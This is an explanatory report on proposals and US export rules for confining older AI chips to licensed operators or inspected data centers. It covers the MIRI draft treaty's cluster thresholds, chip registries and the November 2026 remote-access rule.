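# Confining Older AI Chips to Licensed or Inspected Data Centers

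## What are legacy AI chips, and what would it mean to confine them?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point, can perform 989 trillion operations a second and cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. One firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain.

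Legacy AI chips are chips already made or sold without built-in controls that an outside party can rely on. They include most AI chips in use today, and outsiders have no trustworthy way to find out where they are or what they compute. Some governments need to know where AI chips are so they can keep them away from rival militaries. Some researchers want states to be able to halt the training of dangerous models, which requires knowing both where the chips are and what they compute. Regulators are interested in chips because each one is in one place at a time and very few factories can make them, whereas anyone can copy a data set or a finished model almost for free.

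One proposed response is confinement, in which a government would let legacy chips run only under a licensed operator or at a registered site open to inspection. Owners and customers would use the chips remotely.

### Chips, clusters and how to count them

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

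Analysts compare chips of different makes by converting their speed into H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The unit leaves out memory, which also limits what a chip can train, though Scher and colleagues judge that speed matters more.

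An H100 working on 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, which Scher and colleagues treat as realistic but optimistic, would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers therefore join many chips into a cluster. Those at the frontier typically use more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Chips in a cluster exchange intermediate results throughout training and sit idle when the links between them are slow, so any sensible definition of a cluster has to take the links into account. Under the MIRI draft, chips in separate machines count as one cluster if they share a location, if they work on a job together, or if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers.

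Training creates or changes a model, while inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a user's question, and needs far less hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the family that includes the H100) to train, but that a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. A rule for large clusters would therefore cover the people able to train such a model but not many of those able to run a copy. Barnett concludes that governments should stop developers from training catastrophically dangerous models, because containing one later would mean monitoring even small clusters.

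### What built-in controls would do

An on-chip mechanism, also called a hardware-enabled mechanism, is a feature in or attached to a chip that reports or limits its location or use. The chip can help establish its location by exchanging signed messages with servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in the reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, and an exporter could use this to show that chips sold to a buyer in one country had not moved to another. The mechanism can also record how much computation a job used and which chips took part, so that a developer could prove that a training run stayed under a limit without handing over its code. Finally, the chip can block unauthorised work by requiring a valid cryptographic licence and slowing down or stopping once the licence expires.

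The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can read all data and instructions passing in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes the secret key it uses to sign its reports. Its designers are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security or on the complexity of the rules.

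None of this helps much with H100s that are already installed, because they shipped without location reporting or operating licences. The H100 does have a related feature, confidential computing, which encrypts data and supports some verification of what the hardware is running. But Petrie and colleagues noted that, as of April 2025, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread across several chips, as all large training runs are.

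Where a feature does exist, the chip's owner can attack it with physical access and no time limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that current chips have much of the required functionality, but that hardware-based monitoring was unproven at scale and a well-resourced attacker could compromise some of the mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that for rival states to trust the same computing facility, each would need confidence in every company along the supply chain, since any of them might have introduced a vulnerability.

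*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that manufacturers could add location checks and periodic authorisation through firmware, the code closest to the hardware, without redesigning anything, and it cites the H100 as a chip that already has useful security features. It does not promise perfect security. Chips already sold pose a more basic problem, because someone has to install the update. Petrie and colleagues' design addresses this by blocking any chip that misses a scheduled update, every three months in their example. An ordinary H100 has no such deadline, so its owner can keep the old firmware. Smugglers would not install the update, though a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for support and future orders probably would.

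How much manufacturers could do is disputed. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it. The bill would also accept facility inspections or company attestations in place of signals from the chip, so even if Nvidia confirmed that it could comply, that would not settle whether a chip's location reports can be trusted when an adversary controls the chip.

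### The chips that a mandate would miss

If a government required on-chip mechanisms in all new AI chips, the requirement would not cover chips already sold. These older chips are the easiest to find, because their sellers kept invoices and because, as Barnett notes, most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers.

Chips from domestic producers beyond the mandate's reach pose a different problem. A U.S. rule binds Nvidia but not a Chinese designer using a Chinese factory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, and they list Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system among the clusters their treaty would cover. A Chinese-made chip can be brand new and still count as a legacy chip here, because the term depends on whether outsiders can rely on the chip's controls. Even if outsiders know its location, overseeing it requires the consent of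 the government of the country where it was made or installed.

Chips bought through grey markets may also be hard to confine, because an authority has to find them first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using falsified shipping papers to hide their destination. At H100 prices, that is on the order of 5,000 chips. A smuggled H100 is physically identical to a lawful one but lacks a paper trail. Barnett warns that without formal records, such chips may escape the financial and supply-chain checks that would find the rest.

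### Exempt, retrofit, retire or confine

A government could exempt these chips, regulating only new production and waiting for the old stock to wear out. It could retrofit them with new firmware or an attached security device. It could retire them, by supervising their destruction or keeping them switched off. Or it could confine them to operators or sites it can oversee.

Gomes argues for exempting older chips. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the phase-out of leaded gasoline both tolerated old stock for years while holding new production to a stricter standard, and Gomes expects the ungoverned share of computing power to shrink in the same way as new chips spread. Barnett's analysis supports the opposite conclusion, because even if most hardware is easy to track, the number of chips left over may be enough for one large unmonitored training run. A shrinking share is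 good progress if damage grows roughly in line with the number of ungoverned chips, but even a small share can be too much if the danger is a single secret training run.

Retrofitting older chips with hardware controls would need much of the same groundwork as confining them, because someone has to locate the chips and get to them. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, provided governments are already tracking them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects retrofitting to be quicker than building controls into new chips, for which major design changes reportedly take about three years, but warns that an attacker may find an added device easier to separate from the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) adds that new accelerators take even longer to displace old ones. Because current chips have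 such weak security, Scher and colleagues see centralising them in declared facilities as the only feasible option at present, short of destroying them.

### Licensing the operator or inspecting the site

Confinement can mean licensing operators or inspecting sites, and proposals often blend the two. A government can license a company to run controlled chips and sell access to them, relying on the company to know its customers and follow the license terms. Or it can register and inspect the site, requiring whoever controls a building to report its location and the chips inside, and sending inspectors to check.

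For example, a university might have 64 H100s in eight servers of eight chips each, which would have cost about $2 million in 2025. At the speeds assumed above, the chips could perform 10²² FLOP in under two days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. 64 chips is also well over the 16-chip threshold in the MIRI draft.

Under operator licensing, the authority would ask who runs the machines. Even if the 64 chips were safe in the university's basement, they could not run there without a licensed operator. The university could apply for its own licence, but it would probably have to show that it can secure the servers and carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who each outside user is and who controls that user. Many universities would not think this worthwhile for eight servers. They could instead place the servers with a licensed cloud company, or sell them and rent computing time,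 and have researchers log in from campus.

Under site inspection, the same basement could qualify. The university would report its address, the chips' serial numbers and how the servers connect, then let inspectors count the chips. It would not have to become an approved cloud provider. The chips might still have to leave campus, because an authority with too many small sites to visit could order some of them to merge. Scher and colleagues would let large data centers stay where they are under private ownership, but smaller groups of chips might have to move to a bigger facility. Their owners would keep title to the chips and use them remotely.

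The two arrangements also have different weaknesses. An authority that relies only on a licence cannot know whether all 64 chips are still in the rack, while one that relies only on an inventory cannot know who logged in last night or what they ran. A government worried about both would need to combine the arrangements, and the university would then have to meet both sets of obligations.

### The law as of December 2026

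No government requires confinement, in either form, for all existing AI chips. The closest US rules govern exports and particular customers. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop these companies from renting chips abroad that they may not import (BIS, 2026). An American university that runs its own H100s for its own researchers does not have to register them or hand them over to anyone.

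The Chip Security Act would not change that. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 applies to chips exported to a foreign country, re-exported, or transferred within one (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). It lists periodic on-site audits as one of several acceptable security measures. Congressional leaders want to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). A day later, the final text was still to come (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

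## What do the proposals require?

Most proposals for overseeing AI chips would leave the chips where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Only the MIRI draft treaty would also gather chips into monitored facilities, so it shows most fully what confinement could mean in practice.

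### What Article V demands

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. A coalition led by the United States and China would administer the system through a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body.

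Article V regulates chips because nobody can enforce a training limit on hardware they cannot find. It applies to any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, whether or not the chips have built-in controls. Two ordinary eight-chip servers hold exactly 16 chips and are exempt, but a third server in the same building brings all 24 chips under the rules. A single GB200 NVL72, one of Nvidia's newer rack-sized servers, also exceeds the limit.

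Each government would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate every such cluster in its jurisdiction and consolidate it into facilities declared to the technical body. Inspectors must be able to reach these facilities, and the draft suggests a journey of no more than 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Governments should also try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, though the commentary concedes that the difficulty may outweigh the benefit, since the two often share buildings today. The technical body could order a country with too many sites to merge some of them.

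Within the same 120 days, each government would submit a register of its clusters, giving the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Cheating would be easy if chips could move freely between updates, so governments would also have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer, even within the country. The technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, a government could move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

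Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction. An owner could not throw away a broken H100 or sell its parts without permission. Without this rule, an owner could account for any registered chip missing from the data center by claiming it had broken.

Article V forbids breaking up a cluster to escape coverage. The university with 64 H100s from the earlier example could not put 16 in each of four campus buildings, even if the buildings had no fast links between them and each group was within the limit. Someone who had only ever owned 16 chips could keep them at home, but could not link them to other chips, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for banned training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that they notice when somebody builds a new cluster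 from loose chips. Scher and colleagues do not propose registering every chip, because they expect few loose ones to remain once authorities have catalogued the clusters.

Private owners would keep their chips but could no longer choose where to house them and would have less freedom in how they used them. Running existing models and doing small training runs would remain legal. But if the technical body could not establish that a set of chips was not being used for banned work, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. An owner who had broken no rule could therefore lose the use of the chips because the available checks were not good enough. That risk is greatest for legacy chips, which are the hardest to inspect.

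### A deadline of 120 days or two years

An appendix to the draft sets out a staged schedule that starts with the largest clusters. The right-hand column below shows how long the smallest cluster in each size range would take to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the ban begins.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Authorities register it by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the bottom of the range |
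|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The two time columns nearly match. Scher and colleagues put large clusters first partly because they can reach the training limits soonest and partly because they are the easiest to find. They also expect the early stages to capture most of the hardware. If cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very large clusters holding most of the chips, then most chips come under monitoring quickly even though most clusters do not.

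The match holds only at the bottom of each range. A hidden cluster of 99 H100s would need about 118 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could complete six banned runs before the year-two deadline.

The schedule also conflicts with the treaty it accompanies. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate, register and consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows until year two for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The two deadlines could be partly reconciled if they apply to different owners. The appendix requires all owners to report their clusters on day 1 and expects the reports to be complete by day 100, which would leave the rest of the two years for finding owners who did not report. But Article V also requires governments to finish consolidating the clusters within 120 days, and the appendix's schedule does not meet that deadline on any reading.

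The university's 64 chips need about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 120-day rule would put them in a declared facility before a secret run of that size could finish. Under the appendix, a university that hid its chips could finish four such runs by the deadline.

The commentary on Article V adds a third timetable as an example of how negotiators might phase in the rules. Clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days to comply, and those above 10,000 would have another 30. A cluster of 20,000 could therefore face a deadline of day 1, day 40 or day 120, depending on which timetable negotiators adopted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

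The 120-day limit looks more realistic for paperwork than for moving hardware. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate large data centers in days or weeks, but that moving smaller clusters to central sites could take longer because those sites may need to expand first. They assume that governments would prepare before the treaty took effect by tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and fitting out facilities to receive chips. In their example of how negotiations might unfold, consolidation comes only in the fourth of six stages, after the United States and China have exchanged data center locations and tested verification methods on each other.

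### Which chips would have to move

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if their operators added the required security and monitoring. Inspectors would arrive on day 1 to stop anyone from removing chips, while the machines kept serving customers. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of secure facilities, so the university's servers would leave campus. These moves should be under way by day 100.

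The draft does not specify what happens to clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100s. Authorities would begin monitoring them by day 10, but neither the rule for large sites nor the rule for small ones applies. At about $30,000 a chip, these clusters are worth roughly $30 million to $300 million, and their owners would want to know whether to invest in security or prepare to move. The draft requires relocation from any facility that its operator cannot adequately secure or monitor, so the most natural reading is that the decision would depend on the building. Inspectors would still have to use a great deal of judgement.

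### Where the number 16 comes from

The limit follows from how long a small cluster would take to reach the training thresholds. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for training, as on 16-bit ones. At half the 8-bit peak, the rate assumed earlier, each chip therefore runs at its 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For 16 chips, the calculation is then:

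- Combined speed: 16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second
- Time to 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- Time to 10²⁴ FLOP: 100 times as long, or about two years

An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could reach the compute threshold for approval in about a week, but would have to run them continuously for two years to reach the threshold for the ban. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a run of that length as unprecedented and notes that someone might detect it.

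The margin is much smaller for people who start from an existing model. The treaty would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model made before it took effect, and 16 H100s could do that in 73 days. As of mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published many of them for anyone to download. So the 16-chip limit would work fairly well at stopping people from training a powerful new model in secret, but much less well at stopping them from substantially modifying an old one.

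Scher and colleagues also had practical reasons for choosing this number. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all hobbyists would stay under the limit. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find.

### Is the limit too low?

One reader of the proposal objected online that a 16-chip limit is far too strict. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to do that much computation. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough if an unmonitored cluster needed about 50 years to match them. After allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the reader arrived at a limit of about 64 H100s, which would have let the university keep its servers.

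The treaty's drafters replied that the calculation should use 8-bit speeds, which alone halves the reader's answer to about 32 chips. But they attributed most of the disagreement to the choice of target, because the reader measured the time needed to reach the frontier, while the treaty bans training at 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times less compute than the frontier.

MIRI's main reason for the lower target is uncertainty. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, when it may be too late to contain it. MIRI also argues that frontier models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons or automating AI research. In addition, the same amount of training computation produces more capable models each year. MIRI expected one or two years to pass before any such treaty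 took effect, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP then would be stronger than one trained with the same amount when the draft appeared.

Algorithmic progress could also shorten the reader's 50-year margin. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, which would use up the tenfold allowance in about two years. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold, which would use it up in around seven months. The treaty would restrict AI research to slow this progress, so a limit of 64 chips could be safe for decades if the restrictions worked and for only a few years if they did not. The same is true of a limit of 16 chips, though it would stay safe somewhat longer.

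MIRI's proposal is weakest on enforcement. MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but it gave this problem little weight when choosing the thresholds. Another reader argued that it should have been central. If someone found a way to train a superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, 16 H100s could do it in under two hours, and no realistic limit on clusters would help. The draft allows the cluster limit to be raised or lowered. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents, a single standard server, as a possible lower limit.

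### Registering chips without moving them

A lighter approach would leave old chips in place and track them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose this as part of a system in which new AI chips contain a sealed FlexHEG processor. A country could otherwise stockpile chips without the processor and use them to train forbidden models.

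The proposals would begin with a census of existing chips, drawn from manufacturers' records and any government registries. Owners would register their chips, and data centers would register too. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that registered owners still controlled their chips and that nobody had wired the chips into a powerful unregistered cluster. At data centers, they would look for clusters missing from the register. Aarne and Petrie also hope that manufacturers could recall some of the old chips and retrofit them with FlexHEG hardware.

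Random checks catch large diversions much more reliably than small ones. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testers who examine one in 1,000 newly made devices for tampering have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. By the same arithmetic, inspectors who checked one in 1,000 registered chips at random would have a 63% chance of noticing that 1,000 chips had disappeared, but only about a 6% chance of noticing the loss of the university's 64. Repeated rounds would improve the odds.

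Aarne and Petrie do not set a size threshold. They suggest the threshold for registering data center chips could be fairly low, because a register is cheap to run and would make stricter oversight easier to add later. They leave negotiators to decide which clusters of old chips need extra oversight and which to prohibit. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, arguing that intelligence agencies and data center inspectors would notice anyone using them on a large scale. The MIRI draft has no such exemption, so a big enough collection of consumer cards would count as a cluster.

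The two designs differ because their authors disagree about how much leftover computing power the world can tolerate. Aarne and Petrie expect developers with the most chips to stay ahead of everyone else and to use their more capable models to build defences. On that view, it is enough to govern the frontier as it moves, and a census that misses a modest number of chips does little harm. Scher and colleagues think that some dangers have no adequate defence, so they want a fixed ceiling that nobody can exceed, and even a few gaps in the census would worry them a good deal.

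*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries as feasible in the near term. It describes a register that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and notes that fewer than two dozen facilities made chips this advanced as of 2023. Having so few facilities makes new chips much easier to register. Officials would have to trace chips already sold through sales records, and any gaps or errors in those records would carry over into the register.

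### Declaring locations

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a hypothetical system in which governments might have to disclose where their data centers are. Inspectors would look for cutting-edge AI chips being moved to or already running in undeclared locations, and for tampering with chips at known sites. Baker does not present this as a policy recommendation. The system concerns training that uses thousands of specialised chips, so a cluster the size of the university's would matter far less than under the MIRI draft.

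Baker assumes that mechanisms on the chips would provide the evidence of what the chips compute, and that inspectors would visit to confirm the mechanisms were present and intact. The scheme would lose that evidence if it were applied to ordinary H100s. Inspectors could still confirm that the chips were where their government had declared them, but they would need another way to learn what the chips were doing.

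Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly if they later find the political will, which is how the strongest nuclear inspection systems developed. This is easier to imagine than a treaty that requires monitoring of every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents from its first day. However, a partial system could leave gaps when they matter most.

### Licences and limits on sales

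Two of the other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison rely on licensing, with much higher thresholds than MIRI's. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both figures ten times higher. Miotti's licensing threshold is about 100 H100s and Aguirre's is about 1,000, counted in 16-bit operations, so the university would not need a licence under either.

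The maximum cluster size would be equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s under Miotti's proposal and 100,000 under Aguirre's. Either limit would rule out today's largest clusters. The MIRI draft limits training runs rather than cluster size, so an enormous data center could keep running existing models under supervision. A cloud company with a very large site might therefore find MIRI's treaty easier to comply with, even though it looks stricter.

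In August 2026, Barnett, who also works at MIRI, proposed that even without a treaty, governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power from cloud companies. Barnett also wants governments to identify existing stockpiles and make AI developers report theirs. The limits would not affect chips that small buyers already own, but they would stop the number from growing, which would make any later consolidation cheaper.

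The table compares what each design would mean for chip owners.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Above what size | Who inspects | What owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | All owners of AI chip clusters in member countries | 16 H100-equivalents | Member governments, coordinated by the Coalition Technical Body | Title and remote use; large secure sites also keep their chips in place |
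| Baker | Data centers with cutting-edge AI chips | Aimed at training on thousands of chips | Treaty inspectors, with methods adapted from nuclear agreements | Chips at declared locations |
| Aarne and Petrie | Owners of AI chips without FlexHEG; consumer cards probably exempt | Left to negotiators; low for registration | Inspectors making random visits under an international body | Chips in place, unless recalled for retrofitting or part of a prohibited cluster |
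| Miotti and colleagues | Operators and developers who need a licence | About 100 H100s; ban above about 10,000 | On-site inspectors | Chips and their use, within the licence |
| Aguirre | Operators and developers who need a licence | About 1,000 H100s; ban above about 100,000 | No on-site inspectors; relies on reporting and hardware controls | Chips and their use, within the licence |
| Barnett's sales limits | Small buyers of new chips | No figure given | No inspections needed for the sales limit | All chips they already own |

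## Which existing rules already tie AI chips to approved operators or sites?

None of those proposals is law, but US export rules already make some permissions depend on who will run an AI chip and where. Their purpose is narrower than MIRI's: to keep advanced computing power away from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials therefore focus on who owns a foreign data center or rents its chips, and have little concern for what an American company trains at home.

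### Approved operators

A US supplier normally needs a licence to ship top AI chips to a restricted country. In October 2024, the US export-control agency, BIS, issued *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, which let a data center in certain countries apply once for approval as a trusted buyer. Suppliers could then ship to it under a general authorisation instead. The host government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The scheme extended an older programme for other goods, whose members must let US officials review their sites.

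This comes close to a licensed operator at an inspectable site, but joining was voluntary. A data center that disliked the conditions could rely on its suppliers to apply for ordinary licences instead, and one that already had enough chips had no reason to apply.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to make this a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted countries into tiers and gave favoured operators more freedom. A company with "universal" status could build data centers anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries under a single authorisation, according to a government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. In return, it had to pass an intensive application process, certify that it would follow a set of guidelines, and stay within limits on how much of its computing power it placed in different regions.

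Small buyers were exempt from most of these rules. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), a law firm's summary, puts the exemption at 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per recipient per year. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the exemption covered about 1,700 H100s a year.

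BIS considered 1,700 H100s too few to be a significant risk to national security. The MIRI draft's limit is more than 100 times lower, because 1,700 H100s could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. A government can ignore an order of that size if it is trying to stop a rival from building the world's largest clusters, but not if it is trying to prevent every large unapproved training run.

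Industry and some allied governments protested the framework, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Conditions on sales to China

In January 2026, BIS set unusually detailed conditions for exporting some chips to China. The buyer must use strict know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named countries, or whose parent companies are based there. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the hardware matches the licence application.

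A buyer under these terms has to act much like a licensed operator, since it is responsible for what its customers do as well as for the hardware. But the terms currently apply to few new sales. Faisal reports that the United States still allows exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips there.

The administration reportedly drafted a broader rule in March 2026 and then withdrew it. The draft would have varied the conditions by order size, reviving the diffusion framework's distinction between large and small buyers, and would have added provisions for inspection visits to buyers' sites.

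### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses a gap left by earlier BIS guidance. In 2009 and 2014, the agency advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centers could therefore rent out chips to customers in places where exporting the same chips would have required a licence. For example, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could rent H100s located in Malaysia.

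BIS still leaves the renting of computing power largely uncontrolled, and its new control applies to the hardware. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is located in one of those places, so it treats the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm as Chinese.

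"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. A Chinese company renting 750 H100s would be under the threshold, and at the speeds assumed earlier it could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days, or one the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about seven weeks.

Renting 750 chips at each of several sites might not work, because BIS adds together "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might combine them, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could still spread its business among unconnected operators. This would make a single large training run difficult but would hinder inference much less, because each site can run its own copy of the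 model.

The rule also requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the countries of concern, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain the chips, even when American parts make up only a small share of the server, a share that many export rules would ignore.

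A separate part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that all five pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The requirement exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters if the supplier reports the transaction.

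Under current US law, a supplier would need a licence to ship eight servers containing 64 H100s to a university in Kuala Lumpur. It could ship the same servers to an American cloud company's building nearby without one, and the company could then rent them to the university. This is the clearest case in US law of letting chips into a country because of who will run them. It is a rather crude form of operator licensing, because the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of how well it guards a data center in Malaysia. The exclusion from the licence requirement depends on a report from the supplier, whereas a site-based scheme would send someone to count the servers.

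BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed work on the rule, which suggests that the White House saw remote rental as more than a technical gap in export law. The government issued the rule without first inviting comments, and companies have until January 19, 2027 to submit them. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects major implications for many industries and identifies the threshold and the method of combining sites as key issues for companies to raise in their comments. A cloud company with many small foreign customers now has to trace who owns each one and add up what they use, even though most will have nothing to do with China.

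### Does the rule reach chips already installed?

Only six months earlier, BIS guidance dated May 31, 2026 had not required legitimate data center operators to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) noted that this assurance held "until further notice". The guidance did remind exporters that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parents were in the embargoed countries or Macau.

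The November rule applies to some of those chips when their owners change how they use them. For example, a data center operator in Thailand might have imported 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve local banks and now want to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The operator would need a licence even though the chips would stay in their racks, because export law can treat a new use within a foreign country as a transfer. The operator would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

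Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker for one that already has all the H100s it wants or plans to buy from Huawei.

It is less clear whether operators could be held liable for what they did before November. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators would presumably cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

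The Thai data center has no new duties if it keeps serving Thai banks. It does not have to declare its 2,000 chips or let anyone count them, even though they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in six days. The rule applies to an old chip when a particular kind of customer wants to use it, or when someone moves or sells it.

### Renting chips inside the United States

The November licence requirement does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents an H100 in Virginia over the internet, because the chip has not been exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. If the chip were in Thailand, the same rental could need a licence.

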